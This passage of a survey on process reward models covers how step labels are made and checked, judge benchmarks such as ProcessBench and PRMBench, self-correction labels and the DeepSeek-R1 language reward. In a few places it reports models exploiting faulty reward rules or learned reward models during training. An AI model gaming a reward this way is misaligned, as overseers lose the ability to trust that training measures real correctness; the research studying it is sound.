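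Some evidence suggests that verdicts on progress depend on the judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one model to label the work of a system that uses searches to answer questions, then compared these labels with a more advanced model's verdicts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a step offered "new useful information". *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of that question. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison, so the figure is uncertain.

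A judge's view of progress can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on positive and negative steps and used the difference to steer it as it wrote, rather than using their labels to train a process reward model. For one small model, the average share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was 4.39% higher, in relative terms, than with a strong earlier method. GPT-5.6 must have had some ability to tell which steps were worth taking, though an average gain cannot show whether it marked down good but unusual steps.

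### Choosing the labellers and the solutions

Lightman and colleagues screened their labellers before the main phase. They took 30 solutions, marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, and admitted only people who agreed with these labels at least 75% of the time. During the work, they mixed in another 10 to 20 test problems per round, removed labellers whose quality fell too far, and prepared teaching material on common mistakes.

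Such a check selects for agreement with the reference. It screens out people who are careless or don't understand the mathematics, which is its main purpose, but it also counts against someone who correctly accepts a method that the researchers reject. If agreement is counted question by question, a candidate who correctly disagrees with the reference on 8 of the 30 questions agrees on only 73% and fails. This is unlikely in competition mathematics, where the researchers could check their labels against known answers. The risk is greater in subjects where experts disagree about method, because the researchers would then recruit labellers from one side.

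Judge models go through similar selection. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge to write out its reasoning before each verdict and gave it a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the existing label and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers with PhD-level training in computer science check 200 of GPT-5.6's labels, and both accepted 86.5% of them. The reviewers read the judge's justification and decided whether it was correct and supported the label. Their acceptance shows the labels were defensible, but they might have chosen different labels if they had seen only the steps.

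#### When labels conflict

The simplest policy for conflicting labels is a majority vote. *Athena* (2025) instead uses a weaker and a stronger model to compute labels from final answers, and keeps only the steps that get the same label from both. This removes many labeling errors, but it could also remove unusual steps that only the stronger model can use.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, let the process reward model correct its own training labels. If its score for a step differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label before the next round of training. They argue that few errors remain after an earlier filter, so a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. That reasoning works for scattered errors. But if most labellers reject an unfamiliar kind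 of step that a few correctly accept, the model will learn to give such steps low scores, and the procedure may then overwrite the correct labels.

Evaluators could also say when they were unsure. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, written for people who grade AI models' mathematical solutions, lets them tick a box for uncertainty and asks them to explain their doubts. PRM800K also had an "unsure" option, but its instructions told labellers to use it sparingly and to mark a step as bad if they could not easily verify it.

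#### Which solutions get labels

Labellers see only the solutions that researchers send them. Lightman and colleagues mostly sent solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each of these contained a mistake that the model had missed. They retrained the model and chose new solutions in each of ten rounds. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen in roughly this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

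As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. Valid solutions by unfamiliar methods usually do reach it, so labellers would rarely have seen them. If the reward model had already learned to give some method low scores, solutions using it would rarely have ranked high enough to reach a labeller who might have corrected the mistake.

### The probability of approval

Xie and colleagues give the usual objective for training a process reward model on step labels. For each step, let y be 1 if the evaluator approved it and 0 if not, and let r be the model's score, between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum over all steps of

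−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

The model gives the same score, r, to steps that look alike to it. If evaluators approved a fraction q of those steps, the average loss on them is −[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)], which is smallest when r = q. For example, if evaluators approved 30 steps out of 100, the model minimizes its loss by scoring each one 0.30, even if all 100 were valid. The model therefore learns the probability that evaluators approve a step, which equals the probability that the step is correct only if evaluators approve every correct step and no others.

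In one important case the difference is harmless. Suppose evaluators accept valid steps at rate a and invalid ones at rate b, whatever the kind of step. If a step is valid with probability P(valid), they approve it with probability

a × P(valid) + b × (1 − P(valid)) = b + (a − b) × P(valid).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, for example, a step that is 90% likely to be valid scores 0.83, one that is 50% likely scores 0.55, and one that is 10% likely scores 0.27. The scores span a narrower range than the probabilities, but they stay in the right order whenever a is greater than b. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) draws the same conclusion for ranking in general. In the example above, a developer who wants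 to accept steps that are more likely to be valid than invalid just has to raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55.

The formula depends on the condition "whatever the kind of step". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checks used for training, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as the response's format or a keyword. A tired labeller's slips are roughly random, but errors from a wrong or narrow standard are systematic because they affect some kinds of step more than others.

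When the error is systematic, each kind of step has its own a and b, and the model can learn a different approval rate for each kind it can recognise from the text. The order sometimes stays the same, as Menon and colleagues show for a class of errors in which, roughly, evaluators make the most mistakes on cases that really are close to 50–50. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors are more likely to mislabel than a clear one. Unfamiliar steps need not fit this pattern, because a step that is certainly valid can look doubtful to someone who doesn't know the method.

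### From step scores to a solution score

Developers have to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, so their score for a solution estimates the chance that every step would be approved. They also tried using the lowest step score. For each method, they tested counting neutral steps as positive and as negative, which amounts to deciding whether a good step has to make progress. The four versions performed similarly on their problems, picking a correct solution between 77.4% and 78.2% of the time. The best one multiplied the scores and counted neutral steps as positive.

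Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note. Eight steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.66, and sixteen have a product of 0.44. This can rank a flawed solution above a valid one even when the evaluator's errors are random. If each valid step contributes a factor of a = 0.9 and each invalid step b = 0.2, a valid twenty-step solution scores 0.12, while a two-step solution with one invalid step scores 0.18.

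#### An invented example

In an invented example, evaluators approve familiar valid steps at a rate of 0.95, unfamiliar valid steps at 0.30, and errors that look familiar at 0.35. A process reward model that has learned these rates exactly scores two eight-step solutions. One is valid throughout but has three unfamiliar steps. The other uses only familiar methods and contains one error.

| | Valid solution, three unfamiliar steps | Flawed solution, one familiar-looking error |
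|---|---|---|
| **Product** | 0.95⁵ × 0.30³ ≈ 0.02 | 0.95⁷ × 0.35 ≈ 0.24 |
| **Lowest score** | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The flawed solution scores higher under all three methods, and almost twelve times as high by product. The other solution would score lower even with only one unfamiliar step, since 0.95⁷ × 0.30 is about 0.21.

These evaluators could still do better than chance on both familiar and unfamiliar steps. If they approved invalid unfamiliar steps at a rate of 0.10, they would favour valid steps over invalid ones within each group. The order is wrong only when a familiar step is compared with an unfamiliar one, so a test that measured accuracy separately on each group could miss the reversal.

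More labels do not help, because they only make the model's estimate of what evaluators approve more precise. With 100 labels each for unfamiliar valid steps and familiar-looking errors, the estimated approval rates would be so imprecise that the valid steps would rank above the errors by luck a little more than one time in five. With 10,000 labels each, the valid steps would almost always rank below the errors.

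A majority vote makes the misranking in this example worse. If three evaluators vote independently at the same rates, approval of unfamiliar valid steps falls from 0.30 to about 0.22, while approval of familiar valid steps rises from 0.95 to 0.99. When the step scores are multiplied, the valid solution now scores about 0.01 and the flawed one about 0.27. Correcting the order would require changing the approval rates, for example by finding evaluators who know the unfamiliar method.

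### Selecting answers or training a model

Lightman and colleagues used their scores only to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. When scores are used this way, a mistaken one can lead to the wrong choice, but it does not change what the model writes. Any valid solution is still in the pool, and a better evaluator could find it later.

Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored reasoning more likely. In one common method, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* explains that if the reward has only random errors, the rate b cancels out in this comparison because it is the same for every response. This leaves the useful signal multiplied by a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. With a = 0.9 and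 b = 0.2, the signal has 70% of its full strength but still points in the right direction.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-generated supervision can introduce such errors, so replacing human labellers with a judge model does not remove the problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect by adding faulty rules to the reward. When a rule always rewarded incorrect responses containing "Certainly", training levelled off below the best performance, and when the trigger was "python", training collapsed. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost normally.

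These experiments used verdicts on whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about step scores. They also suggest that wrongly rejecting correct responses can do less harm than wrongly accepting incorrect ones. When *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* added a rule that rejected correct responses because of their format, training changed little. But a model can change its format without changing how it solves a problem. If evaluators reject a method, the model can avoid the penalty only by using another method, which it may not have for some problems.

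## How often people and AI judges misjudge reasoning steps

The approval rates in the example above were invented. Researchers estimate real ones by giving evaluators solutions with errors in known places and counting how often they accept invalid steps and how often they reject valid ones. The two mistakes need separate counts because an evaluator can avoid either one entirely by giving every step the same verdict.

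### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Developers still use it to compare AI judges. The problems come from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, the harder MATH collection, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which reach the level of the mathematical Olympiads. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the errors.

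The judge reads a whole solution and either identifies the first wrong step or says that every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues ignore everything after the first error, because it is unclear how to judge a step that reasons correctly from a false premise. If step four concludes that x = 2 when x is 3, step five may do correct algebra with the wrong number. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, counts a step as an error if it relies on an earlier mistake.

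ProcessBench reports two accuracies. If f is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and s is the percentage of sound solutions it accepts, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2fs / (f + s)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a language model specialised in mathematics, accepted 96.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these figures is 57.7, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 31.7.

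Two judges can have similar F1 scores but tend to make different mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the language models QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.8 and 54.6. QwQ found more of the errors, but it rejected 45% of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5 rejected 7%. A model trained on QwQ's verdicts would lose credit for valid work far more often than one trained on Qwen2.5's.

The figure for flawed solutions also combines several kinds of failure. A judge fails if it approves the whole solution, rejects a valid step before the first error, or accepts the first error and flags a later step. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report that a judge that could not see the later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and approved the whole solution in 13.2%. Nearly three-quarters of its failures therefore came from pointing to the wrong step.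 When the judge could read the rest of the solution, it pointed to the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped penalising detours that later steps used.

### Harder problems and weaker judges

When ProcessBench came out in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average F1 of 87.9 across the four collections, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. In 2026, GPRM-14B, the larger of the two models in the *GPRM* paper, scored 75.8, a big improvement for process reward models but still below o1-mini's score. All the general-purpose models in the paper's ProcessBench comparison date from 2024, so it does not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

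The table gives two percentages for each judge: flawed solutions in which it named the right step, then sound solutions it accepted.

| Problems | Model trained on PRM800K (2024) | o1-mini (2024) | GPRM-14B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 53.1 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 97.9 | 62.3 / 93.4 |
| **MATH** | 48.0 / 90.1 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 72.2 / 88.0 |
| **OlympiadBench** | 35.7 / 87.3 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 70.8 / 77.4 |
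| **Omni-MATH** | 29.8 / 86.3 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 72.5 / 78.3 |

The two older judges found fewer errors as the problems became harder. GPRM-14B did not, and its error detection was weakest on the school problems. But it rejected a larger share of sound solutions on harder problems, about one in fifteen on GSM8K and more than one in five on Omni-MATH.

Longer solutions could cause some of this decline, because they give a judge more opportunities for a false alarm. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If GPRM-14B had the same chance of a false alarm at every step, independently of the others, it would accept about 91% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. It accepted 78.3%, so length explains only a small part of the drop.

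The judge's ability also matters. Within the general-purpose Qwen2.5 family, the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an average F1 of 32.6, while the one with 72 billion had 61.2 on the same solutions. But ProcessBench does not break down scores by which model wrote the solution, so it cannot directly show what happens when the writer is stronger than the judge.

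### Planted errors

ProcessBench treats all errors alike. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds judges miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular faults, such as redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions, missing conditions and rules borrowed from a setting where they don't apply. The resulting 6,216 cases have a label on every step and fall into nine categories. The score combines a judge's performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing scores 50.

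The best models at launch scored 68.8, and GPRM-14B has since reached 74.6. People scored 83.8, but this figure comes from three volunteers who judged 450 cases between them. The volunteers had bachelor's degrees or similar qualifications, so experts might do better.

Many judges were far too lenient. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, approved 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of incorrect ones. If its errors were random, the useful signal in reinforcement learning would have 17% of its full strength. GPT-4o approved 82.9% and caught 58.2%, which would give 41%. Skywork-PRM-7B, however, was too strict on ProcessBench, where it accepted only 31.9% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. Zheng and colleagues had set its cut-off score using the school problems. With a cut-off chosen for OlympiadBench, it accepted 48.1%.

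One of the nine categories appears to test whether judges accept different correct solutions to the same problem. Nearly every model scored above 90, but this category contains no errors, so a judge that approves everything gets full marks. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on it but 49.4 overall, which is slightly worse than guessing. These scores are poor evidence that judges recognise valid but unfamiliar methods.

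Picking correct answers was also a poor test of how well a model judges steps. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. The models' success rates had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their PRMBench scores. The success rates ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so the models' ranking on this task may be mostly noise, but their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5.

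Song and colleagues extended the test to physics, chemistry and biology. Process reward models scored about two points lower on average on the biology and chemistry sets than in mathematics, but the best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored higher. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a language model prompted to act as a judge, fell from 57.4 in mathematics to 42.3 in biology and 43.2 in chemistry. A model planted the errors in all these sets, so they provide little evidence about how well judges assess steps whose correctness scientists would dispute. Neither benchmark covers law or medicine. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* that many open-domain tasks have no step-level verifier.

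### How far experts agree

The people who label these benchmarks often disagree. Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to find the first error in each ProcessBench solution or say that it had none. If the three disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts until three gave the same verdict, and dropped the solution if that never happened. About 30% of solutions were lost during annotation, mostly for this reason.

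| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First three experts agreed (flawed solutions)** | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| **First three experts agreed (sound solutions)** | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| **Solutions with correct answers that contain an error** | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

These figures cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. The first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions they saw, including the discarded ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that divided experts, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias it. A judge's score on the remaining solutions probably overstates how well it would do on all of them.

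Zheng and colleagues also gave the experts the reference answers and solutions, because at first the experts hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem. This probably made the labels more accurate, but it means the figures do not show how well experts judge steps when nobody knows the answer.

Zheng and colleagues had one way to catch errors that all the experts missed. They removed solutions in which the experts had found no error but the final answer didn't match the reference answer, since one of the two must be wrong. This happened less than 1% of the time. The check can't detect missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer, and the last row of the table shows that such solutions often contain errors on hard problems.

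### People and AI judges in physics

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and harder questions. The 79 physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions for AI models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 79, which gave 237 solutions without planted errors.

In a pilot, six annotators judged the same 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but 43.4% of the time on exactly where the first one was. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised this to 64.3%. In discussion, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

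For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against Claude's verdicts and gave its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The physicists and the AI models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

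This comparison shows that at least one side often misplaced the error, but not which side. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label, and consulted other AI models. He set 42 of the 237 labels himself, including those for 16 of the 24 solutions that reach a correct answer despite a faulty step. The labels for this important group therefore depend heavily on one person.

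#### Reviewing labels instead of making them

In other studies, people review an AI model's labels without first making their own. The two reviewers in the study described earlier, who accepted 86.5% of GPT-5.6's step labels, worked this way. This may be one reason they accepted labels so much more often than the physicists agreed with the AI models, although the tasks also differed.

For *ATBench* (2026), a set of records of AI agents' actions, five of its authors reviewed every label. They changed the overall "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on only five records, but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the type of failure. As in physics, the overall verdict was more stable than the details. Reviews can also leave out the most important labels. *OpenClawBench* (2026) reports a human check of 100 steps taken by AI agents, but it covered only descriptions of what the agent was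 doing, such as reading a file or running code, and not the final verdicts on whether the agent had behaved abnormally.

#### Judging the answer instead of the argument

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight AI judges look for errors in the 237 solutions. The judges ranged from the comparatively weak Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, a frontier model. Their average balanced accuracy was 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Some judges were probably weaker than the models whose work they judged, but the average combines weak and strong judges, so it does not show how much of the difficulty came from that gap.

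Giving the judges the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy to 0.796. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share they flagged of solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step fell by 8 points, which could be chance. These changes are too small to explain the whole rise in balanced accuracy, so the judges must also have passed more of the sound solutions. They seem to have used the correct answer mainly to check the solutions' final answers.

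To test this, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges false answers presented as correct, while leaving the solutions unchanged. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged 58 points more. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error in the middle of the reasoning, rejecting valid steps because the conclusion didn't match the answer they had been given.

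This matters for step labels because the labellers for PRM800K and ProcessBench also knew the correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues tested AI judges, so people may not respond as strongly. But a false reference answer could create both kinds of mistake at once. When Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions, they found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

### When the reference labels are wrong

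A benchmark's reference labels are also judgments and can be wrong, so a judge can score higher by repeating the annotators' mistakes than by being right. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is always right scores 95%, while one that matches every label scores 100%.

PRMBench contains an example. The problem is to compute a product of four terms, and a correct solution turns it into a product of squared sines. The altered solution then goes wrong by using a formula for the sum of two sines. Its ninth step states the formula:

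sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2)

This identity is true, but the reference label marks the step as an error, apparently because the formula doesn't help with a product. A later statement that the work so far "doesn't help us compute the original product of sines" is also true and also labeled an error. A Gemini model approved both steps and lost credit for them. It also accepted some real errors, and scored 62.5% on this problem. GPT-4o rejected both true steps and scored 93.8%, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the benchmark's altered solutions.

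Song and colleagues had five volunteers check 10% of the 6,216 cases, and over 92% of those checked passed. If the sample was typical, up to about 500 of all the cases could be faulty. The volunteers judged whether each altered solution was plausible, wrong and in the right category. They could pass a case that contained a real error without noticing that another step was mislabeled.

The risk grows when a judge is trained on the same labels later used to test it. Because PRMBench is built from PRM800K, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves every model trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison. This rule would exclude GPRM, whose second training stage used PRM800K. The overlap probably explains little of GPRM's score, since the smaller GPRM model scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it. But its first stage used correct solutions with planted errors, much like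 those in PRMBench, which could also have helped.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a process reward model without human labels, using a language model's estimates of where the first errors were in several solutions at once. The reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on ProcessBench than the same language model judging each solution separately. During development, however, they ran into a simple version of the problem Yang and colleagues describe. The estimates could become misleadingly confident when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so they had to add a correction.

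Independent evidence can expose some shared mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues found the faulty reference answers by checking the physics, and corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Evidence about steps is harder to get. If every ProcessBench expert rejects a valid step in a solution with a correct answer, the solution is labeled as flawed in the benchmark, and a judge that rightly accepts the step loses points. The experts found errors in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, and no one can tell from the final answers alone how many of those verdicts were wrong.

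## When valid reasoning is marked down because it is unfamiliar

If an evaluator rejects valid steps because its standard is too narrow, the rejections should be concentrated on methods it does not know or does not favour. A count of rejected valid steps does not show the cause. Evidence of harm is most direct where models correct their own mistakes or mix languages. It is weaker for unusual solution paths and for differences between cultures and professions.

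### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

A direct test would give a judge two correct solutions to each of many problems, one using the usual method and one using a rarer method, and compare how often it accepted each. PRMBench's category of alternative correct solutions is a poor substitute because a judge that approves everything scores well on it, and the scores do not show how unusual the methods were.

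Training data could teach an evaluator to mark down valid but unfamiliar steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a step evaluator by aligning a model's incorrect solutions with a reference solution. Suppose the reference solution uses long multiplication to compute 48 × 52, while the model correctly starts with 50² − 2² but then miscalculates 50² as 2,400. The two solutions differ from the first line, so the alignment could label the valid first step as the error instead of the miscalculation.

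Filters can also exclude a method because of its wording. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a prompt for checking whether a solution "aligns precisely with a given standard answer". The prompt forbids signs of doubt or hypothetical reasoning, such as the phrase "let us assume". Other examples, such as "the provided solution seems wrong", suggest that the aim was to remove solutions that dispute the material the model was given. But many valid proofs begin with an assumption. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that it is a fraction and derives a contradiction, so a judge that applied the prompt literally would reject the opening line. This harm is hypothetical, since a sensible judge might make an exception.

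Another way to label steps, the Monte Carlo method, needs no reference solution. A language model writes several completions of the solution from the step in question, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. A step from any method can pass, but only if the model can complete the solution from there. If the model makes eight attempts from a valid step and each has a 50% chance of success, the step will be labelled incorrect only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). If each attempt has a 5% chance, the step will be labelled incorrect 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

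In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much these labels depend on the completing model. They had two models label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. Some of the disagreement probably came from invalid steps that one model recovered from, so the figure does not show how many valid steps were marked wrong. More attempts per step would keep some valid but unfamiliar steps from being marked wrong. With fifty attempts, the 66% in the example would fall to 8%. But even eight attempts per step, for nearly a million steps, took Yang and colleagues about 23,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

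### Mistakes that the model corrects

Newer reasoning models often write long solutions in which they recheck an earlier step, go back and try something else. Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" and found an average of 2.5 per solution on school problems and 12 on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. An evaluator who knows only solutions that go straight to the answer may treat this backtracking as failure.

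Suppose a model writes:

1. 48 × 52 = 50² + 2².
2. That is more than 50 × 50, but two different numbers that add up to 100 must have a smaller product.
3. The sign was wrong, so 48 × 52 = 50² − 2² = 2,496.

An evaluator who stops at the first error rejects step 1 and never labels the correction. One who counts every later step as incorrect, like the annotators for *AutoPRM*, wrongly marks step 3 as incorrect. If these labels served as rewards, the model would gain nothing by correcting itself, because it would get the same step rewards for carrying on to the wrong answer of 2,504. Only a separate reward for the final answer would favour the correction.

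The rule remains common. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the usual training data as solutions paired with the position of the first wrong step. That position alone cannot show whether a later step corrected the error.

Yang and colleagues replaced this rule with two others. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. They had OpenAI's o1 label steps by these rules, used the labels to train a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with existing models.

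These rules require the judge to tell corrections from expressions of doubt. In one solution that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a point C lies on a 120° arc between A and B, and the model concludes that the angle ACB is 60°. It then writes "Wait, no", reasons further, and returns to 60°. The angle is actually 120°, because C lies on the arc and not on the opposite side of the circle. A judge could mistake the second look for a correction.

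Yang and colleagues tested existing process reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other contained errors that the model writing the solution had later corrected. In a separate test, they measured how the reward models judged individual steps.

| Process reward model | Error-free solutions judged correct | Self-corrected solutions judged correct | Valid steps accepted | Accepted steps that were valid |
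|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B** | 98% | 88% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| **MathShepherd-PRM-7B** | 79% | 27% | 37.6% | 86.3% |
| **Skywork-PRM-7B** | 93% | 59% | 35.1% | 93.6% |
| **Yang and colleagues' model** | – | – | 80.6% | 85.0% |

All three existing models did worse on self-corrected solutions, and two of them rejected more than 60% of valid steps. But part of the gap between the two sets of solutions comes from the scoring convention. Self-corrected solutions contain errors, so a model that scores a solution by its worst step, or by multiplying the step scores, should reject them.

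The high rejection rates for valid steps are harder to justify, but the first-error rule may not be their main cause. When Yang and colleagues trained their own model on PRM800K, whose labels stop at the first error, it accepted 96.3% of valid steps. Another model they trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 99.4%, although the Math-Shepherd project's published model accepted only 37.6%. Labels alone therefore cannot explain how strict a model is. The underlying language model and the cut-off score probably matter too.

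Yang and colleagues' own model was more balanced, though it still rejected almost one in five valid steps. It had some advantage in this test because o1 had supplied its training labels and also helped label the test.

Their model picked a correct solution from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. But another experiment suggests that labels after the first error were not much more useful than other labels. With the same solutions, a reward model trained on every label scored 79.2% and one trained only on labels up to the first error scored 78.0%. The second model also scored 79.2% when it was given extra solutions to match the number of labels. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on every label still scored higher, 23.3% to 16.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

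These comparisons used the reward model to choose among finished solutions. They show that current judges often mishandle self-correction and that fixing the labels slightly improves answer selection, but not whether rewards based on first-error labels would teach a model to stop correcting itself.

### Reasoning that people find hard to read

An evaluator may also want reasoning that people can read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes what happened when its researchers dropped most such requirements and then restored some.

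DeepSeek's researchers first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct answers and another for placing the reasoning between designated tags. They did not reward individual steps or start from human examples of reasoning. They hypothesized that such examples limit exploration and cap performance, because a model that copies human thinking might not find better ways of reasoning that people don't use. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had observed that a model trained against them at large scale learns to exploit their weaknesses.

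During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check its work and explore alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how. This is good evidence that human examples of reasoning were unnecessary for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that such examples would have done harm, because showing harm would require a comparison with the same model trained from human examples.

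R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore added thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking, and a "language consistency" reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words.

A response with 180 English words out of 200 would score 0.9 if the target language were English. The formula does not measure whether the other 20 words were useful.

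*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which the researchers accepted because people preferred the more readable reasoning. In their test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the reward left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse. A stricter requirement, such as insisting on a particular method of proof, might harm performance more or less.

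The training method can magnify small differences in form. DeepSeek used the group comparison described earlier, with 16 responses to each question, and divided each response's difference from the average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 are correct, but half get a language reward of 1.00 and half 0.98. The rewards for correctness cancel out, and the remaining difference becomes +1 for one half and −1 for the other. If half the responses in each language group were wrong, correctness would account for most of the variation, and the same difference in language would add or subtract only about 0.02. A preference about form can therefore have the most influence on problems that the model always solves or always fails.

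#### Imitating human moves in Go

DeepMind made a clearer comparison between human methods and those a program discovered itself in the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play against itself, learning only from the rules and the winner of each game. They also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves.

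A network trained on human Go games predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Someone who judged the two by how closely their moves matched expert play would therefore have preferred the weaker player. Silver and colleagues warn that expert data can limit how good a system trained on it becomes. AlphaGo Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later favored variations that had been unknown. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can stretch across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

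A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and architecture but was also given human games and features designed by people. It had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

The harm from imitation was large in this case, and it was measured. But every game of Go has a winner, and the 40-day training run included 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero could safely abandon human methods because the results showed whether its own were better. Where results are hard to check, it is also hard to tell whether an unfamiliar method is a discovery or a mistake.

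### Different habits of reasoning

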